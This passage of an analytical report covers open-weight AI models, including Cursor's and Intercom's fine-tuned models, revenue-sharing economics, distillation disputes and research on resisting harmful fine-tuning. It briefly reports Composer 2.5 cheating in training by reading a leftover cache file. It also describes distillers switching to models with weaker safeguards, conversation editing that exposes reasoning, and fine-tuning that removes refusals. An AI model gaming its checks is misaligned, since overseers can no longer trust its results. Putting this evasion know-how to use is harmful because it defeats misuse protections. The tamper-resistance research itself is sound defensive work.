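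According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of text, most of it code. It then used RL on software tasks in simulations of the Cursor tool, with the same search, editing and command functions the model would have when customers used it. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalized length, which taught the model to finish easy tasks quickly. Unlike most downstream developers, Cursor trained all the weights rather than a LoRA add-on.

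The technical report compares the resulting model with its base model and with two closed models. Cursor ran the tests itself, but took Claude's Terminal-Bench score from a public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench (Cursor's own test) | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs) | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
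| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

The biggest improvement was 25 points on CursorBench, a test built from Cursor engineers' working sessions. Its tasks have short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests. Cursor designed both the test and the training, so the gain partly reflects how closely the two match. Moonshot reports a bug-fixing score of 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, the base model, which would put Composer 2 less than a point ahead. Cursor's training seems to have improved the model much more at the work its customers do than at other work.

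Unlike Yue and colleagues, Cursor found that RL raised both the average score and the best score over several attempts. RL therefore widened the range of problems its model could solve, which suggests that a downstream developer need not be limited to what the base model can already do.

### How much of the model was Cursor's?

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, TBPN Digest (2026) reported. For Composer 2.5, which soon followed on the same base, Cursor put its own share at 85% in a chart, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. If these figures are right, training an equivalent base itself would have increased Cursor's computing by about a third for Composer 2 and by less than a fifth for Composer 2.5.

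So Cursor contributed a much larger share of the computing than a student with a $370 run on Tinker, where the base model accounts for practically all of it. Even so, the percentages understate what Cursor got from Moonshot, because they leave out the failed experiments that precede a successful pretraining run, the collection of trillions of tokens, and the time all this takes. Cursor also had a reason to emphasize its own share, since critics were accusing it of hiding its reliance on Moonshot when Robinson gave the first figure.

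Most of the extra training for Composer 2.5 went into harder practice tasks. In one method described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests score the attempt. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, so Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch it.

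The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2.5 a score of 63 on its index of coding tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex. An average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5's faster version and $4.14 with Claude. The Claude figure is for its highest reasoning setting, so a typical user would save less than this ninefold difference. At lower settings, however, both rivals scored below Composer 2.5.

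### A customer-service model

Intercom, a software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customer-service questions for other businesses. Fin's main answering model had always come from a large laboratory, first OpenAI and later Anthropic. In spring 2026 Intercom replaced it with Fin Apex 1.0, an open-weight model that it had trained further on its own customer-service records. The training included reinforcement learning based on whether real customers' problems had been solved.

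VentureBeat, citing Intercom's figures, reported that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Apex also cost about a fifth as much to run. The two-point lead is modest and comes from the company's own test, but Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, leaving 22% fewer conversations unresolved.

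Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that pretraining was "kind of a commodity now" and that the hard part was post-training. But Intercom refused to name its base model, partly for competitive reasons, and VentureBeat asked what advantage secrecy could protect if base models were really interchangeable. The next version, Apex 2.0, also casts doubt on McCabe's view, because Fin credits a stronger base model for part of its improvement, an 8.6% rise in confirmed resolutions. Intercom can probably switch suppliers fairly easily, but it still benefits when one of them publishes a better model.

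The project was not cheap, as the company had increased its AI team from about six researchers to 60 over three years. Training a model for a simpler task can cost much less. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT to summarise text, and saved almost all of that money by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

### Sharing the revenue

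*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses how a specialist should share revenue with the company that pretrained its base model, using a game with three steps. The two companies first agree on δ, the share of the product's revenue that the base developer will receive. The base developer then chooses the quality of the general model, α₀. Finally, the specialist chooses how far to improve it, to α₁. In this game, revenue equals the final quality.

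In the version that they work out most fully, each side's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes:

base developer's profit = δα₁ − c₀α₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for each side. The specialist keeps improving the model until one more unit of quality would cost as much as the specialist's share of the revenue from it. The base developer anticipates this and follows the same rule for its own work, which gives:

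α₀ = δ / 2c₀

α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ) / 2c₁

Suppose c₀ is 0.01 and c₁ is 0.02, with revenue in millions of dollars. Any given improvement then costs the specialist twice what it would cost the base developer.

| Base developer's share | Quality of the base | Specialist's improvement | Revenue | Base developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | $25m | $0 | $12.5m |
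| 1/3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | $33.3m | $8.3m | $16.7m |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 8.3 | $41.7m | $16.7m | $12.5m |
| All | 50 | 0 | $50m | $25m | $0 |

A specialist that could dictate terms would still give the base developer a third of the revenue, because the resulting improvement in the base model is worth more than that to the specialist. Combined profit peaks at $29.2 million, when the base developer gets two thirds of the revenue. If the costs were reversed, a base developer that could dictate terms would also give up a third, so that the lower-cost specialist had a reason to do more of the work.

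A company that publishes its model for anyone to use has in effect accepted a zero share of its users' sales, as in the top row. In the economic model, such a company would invest nothing. Moonshot and Z.ai clearly do invest, so they must expect a return from some other source.

Laufer and colleagues leave such outside income out of this calculation, but it is easy to add. Suppose the base developer gets no share of the specialist's revenue but makes 20 cents in another business for every dollar the specialist's product earns. It would then raise the quality of the base to 10. The specialist would add its usual 25, revenue would reach $35 million, and the base developer would make a profit of $6 million. The specialist's profit would be $22.5 million, more than in any row of the table, which helps explain why downstream developers like open weights. But the base would be worse than if the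 specialist had paid a third of its revenue.

Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many specialists, each will improve the model and sell it, sell it unimproved, or stay out of the market. Cursor does the first, and a hosting company that rents out Kimi K2.5 unchanged does the second. The quadratic version of their model also assumes that a better base model does not make the specialist's own improvements any cheaper. That is probably wrong for current models, since Inkling 2 Small needed far fewer training steps than its predecessor to reach the same level. The quadratic version also leaves out competition between base developers, which would make it harder for any of them to demand a share.

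### Who gains from free weights

Chip makers have the most obvious outside income. A company that pays nothing for a model still has to pay for the computing to train and run it, so free models can increase spending on chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its products. Fortune (2026) also links wider adoption of open-weight models to chip sales. Nvidia has published more than 500 models itself.

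Cloud companies gain in a similar way, because they rent out the machines. A base developer can host its own open-weight model for paying customers, as Z.ai does, but competitors can download the same weights and charge less. Moonshot's partnership with Cursor and Fireworks suggests that a base developer can sometimes earn money from a product that another company builds on its model.

Thinking Machines has a different reason to publish weights, because it sells training through Tinker. In July 2026 it released Inkling, its first model, pretrained from scratch. It published the full weights on Hugging Face, and customers could immediately fine-tune the model on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company said Inkling was not the strongest model available and promoted it as a model businesses could adapt. Every business that wants to adapt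 Inkling is a possible Tinker customer. But rival training services can offer the model too, so Thinking Machines pays for all of the pretraining and gets only part of the resulting business.

Inkling also shows how closely these companies depend on one another. Thinking Machines trained it on hardware from Nvidia, one of its investors, and in the last phase of training used data generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's models.

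On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a library of AI models, for $12.93 billion. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people used the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies used it to find, customise or run AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it.

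Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because driving model developers away would reduce demand for its chips. But a site's owner could favour its own products in less visible ways, such as in search results, default settings or the software it supports best. That sort of bias would create extra work for a downstream developer using a competitor's chips, even if the site never formally excluded anyone.

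### The open letter of July 2026

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026, when US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They argued that open weights let many organisations build and adapt advanced models, which creates competition in chips, cloud computing, applications and services as well as in models. They also argued that customers who control their own model are less likely to be locked in to one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

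None of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI signed within about a week, although its initial absence led some later accounts to say it had refused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called it "a later signer" on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, among more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

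Most of the letter's signatories stand to gain from open weights, including the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the large cloud companies, and hosting and training services such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. But self-interest doesn't fully explain who signed. Thinking Machines, whose business depends on open weights, is missing from the August list, while OpenAI and Google signed even though cheap open-weight models compete with their main products. They gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

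Anthropic has been the most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open-weight models are harder to control because a developer can't revoke or update the weights after release. The company also has a commercial reason to worry, since Apex took over work that Intercom used to buy from Anthropic.

### Prices, usage and new entrants

The evidence for the signatories' claim about competition is strongest on costs. Cursor and Intercom both produced models that were much cheaper to run than the closed models they compared them with, and AISI found that even unmodified open-weight models cost less per hacking task.

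Lower costs have not always meant lower prices. Intercom charged customers $0.99 per resolved issue both before and after Apex, so it kept the savings, although customers got better and faster answers. When Cursor replaced Composer 2 with Composer 2.5, it kept its standard price at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, but doubled the price of the faster version, which is the default, to $3 and $15. Neither case shows a large laboratory cutting its prices because specialised rivals had appeared, which would be stronger evidence of competition.

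Usage is harder to measure. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to report how much it uses them, and a download may lead to years of use or none. Huang's figures show that very many people have access to open-weight models, but they don't measure how much of the world's AI work those models do. The shift is clear for at least one company, Intercom, which moved nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations to Apex. Fin was resolving almost two million issues a week. Intercom still used Anthropic's models heavily for other work, including its own programming.

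The record on new entrants is mixed. Cursor and Intercom began training models, but both already had many customers whose work supplied the tasks and scores for RL. Intercom says in its post that its results depended on billions of data points from customer service, and predicts that competitors will need at least a year to catch up. A start-up with access to Tinker but no customers would have no comparable data. Access to training therefore seems to increase competition between application companies and the large laboratories. Within a field such as customer service, however, it may also help the leader pull further ahead, because more customers produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more customers.

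### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies that fine-tune open-weight models depend on other developers to keep publishing good base models, and many of the leading ones come from China. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes open-weight AI as an area that China currently dominates. A US company that builds on a Chinese base model is exposed to policy decisions by both governments. In 2025, the US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

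Base developers can also stop releasing their models openly. Thinking Machines has not committed to open releases of its later models, and Axios suggests that Murati may decide case by case, depending on the risks. Laufer and colleagues' model implies that a company with little outside income has little reason to keep paying for pretraining that others use for free.

If open-weight releases stopped, downstream developers would keep the weights they had already downloaded and could improve them for a while. handyai's *Model Drop* reported that Composer 2.5, which used the same base as Composer 2, scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7%, and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7%. But GPT-5.5 had already reached 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, and a downstream developer with an ageing base would eventually struggle to keep up with laboratories that could train new ones.

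Relying on a closed supplier is riskier in the short term than relying on an open-weight one. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the maximum in the contract. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The research firm IDC (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened OpenAI's own Codex. Cursor's users could still connect to OpenAI's models with their own accounts. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 from anyone who already had a copy of the weights.

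A company that downloads open weights still depends on its computing suppliers. Cursor wrote its training software for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Fireworks generated the model's answers during RL on clusters in the United States and Europe. A company that wants to train at this scale can choose between several hosts, but most of them will be renting out Nvidia hardware. If the price of that hardware rises, free weights save the company a smaller share of its total costs.

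Cursor responded to its dependence on other companies' models by joining a larger company. In April 2026 SpaceX, whose AI business SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The two companies began training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing, at a SpaceX data centre equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By the end of November Cursor, which had become the best-known example of a company building on open weights, was part of a frontier developer. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that its product had been renamed Grok Build.

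## How does it affect the incentives to build frontier models and to make them safe?

Cursor built its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot, according to Anthropic, trained its own models partly on answers taken from Claude. If competitors can cheaply build on the leading developer's work, that developer earns less from its lead and has less time to spend on safety. So far the leading developers have kept investing even though their lead has shrunk. The effect on safety is less clear, because the few documented cases support different conclusions.

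### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wanted its model to get better at fixing software bugs might do the following:

1. Collect prompts, such as 100,000 bug reports with the relevant code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if possible.
3. Discard the answers that don't work, for instance by running each program's tests.
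4. Train the student on the remaining answers with supervised fine-tuning.
5. Use RL to make the student more reliable at similar tasks.

The teacher's answers account for most of the cost of the first four steps. If each answer is 4,000 tokens long and the teacher's owner charges $25 per million tokens written, the answers come to 400 million tokens and cost $10,000. Training Qwen3-8B on all of them once, at Tinker's price, would add about $180.

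A written solution gives the student model a target for every token, including the steps of a method it has never used. Distillation is therefore useful for tasks on which the student never succeeds, where RL has no successes to reinforce.

The teacher model can also help with RL by scoring answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. For tasks that a program can't check, a good scorer may be more useful than a collection of good answers.

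Distillation also needs a capable student model, and a company without one can download an open-weight model. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) describes how DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model and published the results. Developers can later train other models on a student's outputs. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on Kimi K3's outputs, so if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, Inkling 2 Small may have gained some of Claude's skill through K3.

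Distilling a model does not copy its owner's filters and monitoring, and a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is more plausible for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, than for laboratory work.

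### The dispute over Kimi K3

Developers routinely distil their own models. According to 林, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic does this too. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the term "distillation attacks". According to bayesiansapien's summary of *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert argues that the term lumps a standard training method in with faked identities and jailbreaks.

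In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build it. He presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs in K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the White House's account. Nvidia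 profits when more companies train models, and Huang's first post on X, that same week, promoted the industry's open letter on open weights, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Xian was counting from 1 July, when Fable 5 "went public". But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable 5 to June, and ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* gives a gap of 37 days. The dates may refer to different stages of the release, since US officials were still debating in June how Anthropic should release the model.

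Neither 15 nor 37 days seems long enough to develop a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but distillation can come after pretraining. The RL for Inkling 2 Small took only nine days, so Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers late in the process, though they probably wouldn't have made much difference. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert describes training on copied answers as the start of a long process that also involves filtering, more data and extensive RL, and thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3.

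On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Oddly, they list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away, among the models that Moonshot distilled. They also claim that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. These mistakes don't disprove the claim about K3, but they are a reason not to accept it on the agencies' word alone.

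Anthropic published a much more detailed account two days later. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. It alleged that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. But Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had found targeted its Opus models, and it mentioned Fable only in its account of Z.ai. Its evidence therefore supports the general accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but not the specific accusation about Fable 5.

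林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's allegations. China's foreign ministry had already urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Outside analysts can't see Moonshot's training data or Anthropic's logs, so they have to judge from K3's behaviour whether it was distilled from Claude. Similar answers to the same prompts are weak evidence, because a model can also pick up Claude's style from text on the public web. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if Claude's safeguards had kept hacking out of the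 copied answers, but K3 would show the same gap if Moonshot had done little training on hacking.

Moonshot most likely trained K3 on Claude's answers, mainly from Opus models, with little or nothing from Fable 5. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much worse K3 would be without those answers.

The allegations against Z.ai may matter more for safety. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers prepared for GLM-5.3 by turning public data on software flaws into hacking challenges and collecting solutions to them from another US developer's top model. Z.ai had credited all of GLM-5.3's gains to RL and synthetic environments. If Anthropic is right, some of the improvement in hacking probably came from distillation, and a downstream developer's model might improve less if the developer copied only Z.ai's RL.

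### Terms of use and licences

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar ban. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

These companies enforce their terms mainly by cutting off access. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. A year later, OpenAI cut off Cursor, citing doubts about compliance with its terms. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like distillation, bans the accounts behind them and requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. But banned users can return under other names. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

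Suing would be difficult because model outputs aren't copyrighted, as several experts pointed out to Shen's readers during the K3 dispute. A developer would have to rely largely on its contract, which binds only the people who accepted it. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Someone who downloads the resulting model is another step removed from the contract. Critics could also respond to Anthropic's complaint about copying by pointing out that it paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had trained on pirated books, as Fortune (2026) noted.

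Licences for open-weight models vary more. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, and GLM-5.3's MIT licence allows almost any use. Meta's early Llama licences banned using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 but required anyone who distributed a model trained this way to start the model's name with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta to use Llama.

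Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi, but this did not test the clause because Cursor had a partnership with Moonshot.

### Does it still pay to be first?

A frontier developer pays for training up front and earns the money back while customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. 林 reports Klein's argument that unauthorised distillation lets competitors develop models faster and charge less. Anthropic would lose sales to those competitors. It also supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

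Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that it can sell for 12 months. It earns $200 million a month until a rival catches up, and less afterwards. Its total earnings then depend both on how long it leads and on how many customers stay:

| Length of lead | Earnings if income then falls to $40m a month | Earnings if income then falls to $100m a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $2.4bn | $2.4bn |
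| 6 months | $1.44bn | $1.8bn |
| 3 months | $0.96bn | $1.5bn |

With a six-month lead, the model earns back its cost whether most of the income disappears or half of it stays. With a three-month lead, it still makes a healthy profit if half the income stays, but it loses money if most of it disappears.

Estimates of the US lead over China have fallen, though they depend heavily on the test. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A month later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text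 answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and estimates that it is at least four months behind the frontier, most likely six, because it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. K3's weak hacking results fit that view. The frontier lead therefore seems closer to around half a year than to a few weeks, at least for demanding work.

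Followers have put pressure on prices. Axios reports that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that GLM-5.2 cost as little as a quarter of what comparable closed models cost. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, found K3 usable in Anthropic's coding tool but preferred Opus for difficult decisions. Dubach argues that a cheaper model can weaken premium prices without winning every benchmark, especially when users can switch models inside familiar software. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the leader loses some of the easier work to cheaper models while keeping the hardest.

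Investment has not obviously fallen. SpaceX and Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch in 2026. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba, which has also invested in Moonshot, previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights and promised to publish them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, then Fable 5, and then Opus 5 by August. Pressure from followers may have led Anthropic to move faster, but competition from OpenAI and Google would have given it reason to do so anyway. Companies also committed to much of this spending before K3 appeared, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if the lead fell to three months.

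Developers that rely on distillation also depend on the leaders' models, so they would slow down too if the leaders stopped investing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a student model can keep improving through RL after it has learned what it can from its teacher, so the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated this dependence when he said that China distils US models and so can "never get ahead".

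### Safety as a competitive cost

A month of safety testing uses up a twelfth of a 12-month lead but a third of a three-month one, if the follower keeps working while the leader tests. A rival that makes its own advances does keep working, but one that relies on distillation can't copy a model until it has access to it, so delaying the release also delays the copy. Testing therefore shortens the leader's lead less against imitators than against independent rivals, though it still postpones revenue.

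Safeguards can also drive customers away. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its security emergency because closed models had failed to help. A developer that publishes weights avoids the cost of monitoring how people use their own copies, and it doesn't lose customers who dislike identity checks.

Measures against distillation add to the burden on honest customers. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. This makes copied answers less useful for training, but it makes it harder for outside researchers to check how the model reached a conclusion. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and might never find out.

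However, businesses will pay more for a supplier they can trust. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot exposed customers' private code and working passwords to another company by forwarding requests. 林 advises companies in Taiwan to ask AI suppliers who actually processes their requests and where the data goes, and suppliers with good answers can compete on more than price.

But buyers have less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse than for reliability, because those safeguards mainly protect other people. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps secrets, but it gains almost nothing from the model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon. Competition is therefore likely to reward reliability but not protection against misuse, unless laws or the risk of scandal give developers a reason to prevent misuse.

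A safeguard against misuse can also protect the developer's investment. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in praising Fable's defences, but the account also reflects badly on its own Opus 4.6. If the account is accurate, strong safeguards protected Fable, but Z.ai targeted other models instead.

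Open-weight models can also improve everyone's safety methods. Arditi and colleagues needed access to weights to discover how refusals work, and developers of closed models can use that finding without publishing anything. Researchers can test a published model without its developer's permission, which makes exaggerated safety claims easier to expose.

### When a rival's release changes a safety decision

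The clearest example is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and that August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Competition seems to have helped push OpenAI towards a release it can't reverse, but the decision to release also led OpenAI to carry out its demanding malicious fine-tuning tests.

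OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

A more recent example is ambiguous. In June 2026, as GLM-5.2 was attracting attention, OpenAI made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Axios covered both events in one article but did not report that one caused the other. OpenAI had a reason to make the change even without GLM-5.2, because it was also competing with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which GPT-5.5-Cyber beat on key benchmarks.

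Anthropic tightened some of its controls in the same period. It strengthened its distillation detection when it launched Fable 5. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. These controls make Claude harder to copy, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep them even when a rival offers a model without them.

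## Can a model be released in a form that resists harmful training?

Anthropic could tighten its controls on Claude because it still held the weights. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights, so any lasting protection has to be in them at release. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data is the most promising method so far, at least for biology. Defences that developers add after pretraining have mostly failed when other researchers tested them.

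### What a defence can achieve

No known method makes harmful training impossible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the resources required. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this with safe ratings in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

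To rate how well a model resists harmful training, researchers need a unit for the attacker's effort, and the choice of unit can change whether a defence looks strong or weak. Most count training steps, the number of times the attacker updates the weights. But a single step can cover eight examples or 64, so some researchers count examples or tokens instead, which also indicates how much harmful text the attacker has to find. Others count GPU hours or money.

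Researchers testing a defence also have to decide when it has failed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) counts only attacks that lower a model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less, because someone misusing a model needs it to remain competent.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the model still contains the knowledge they withhold. If a model was not trained on text about a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

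Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The second was a small language model that read the flagged documents and discarded the ones about dangerous subjects. It used about 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document.

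The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without the question text and added a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

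The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects.

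The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost only about $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many and that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect data to be the real obstacle, because WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. The need for data could stop an amateur, but a state weapons programme would already have the documents and the biologists.

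An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made this attack less effective, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

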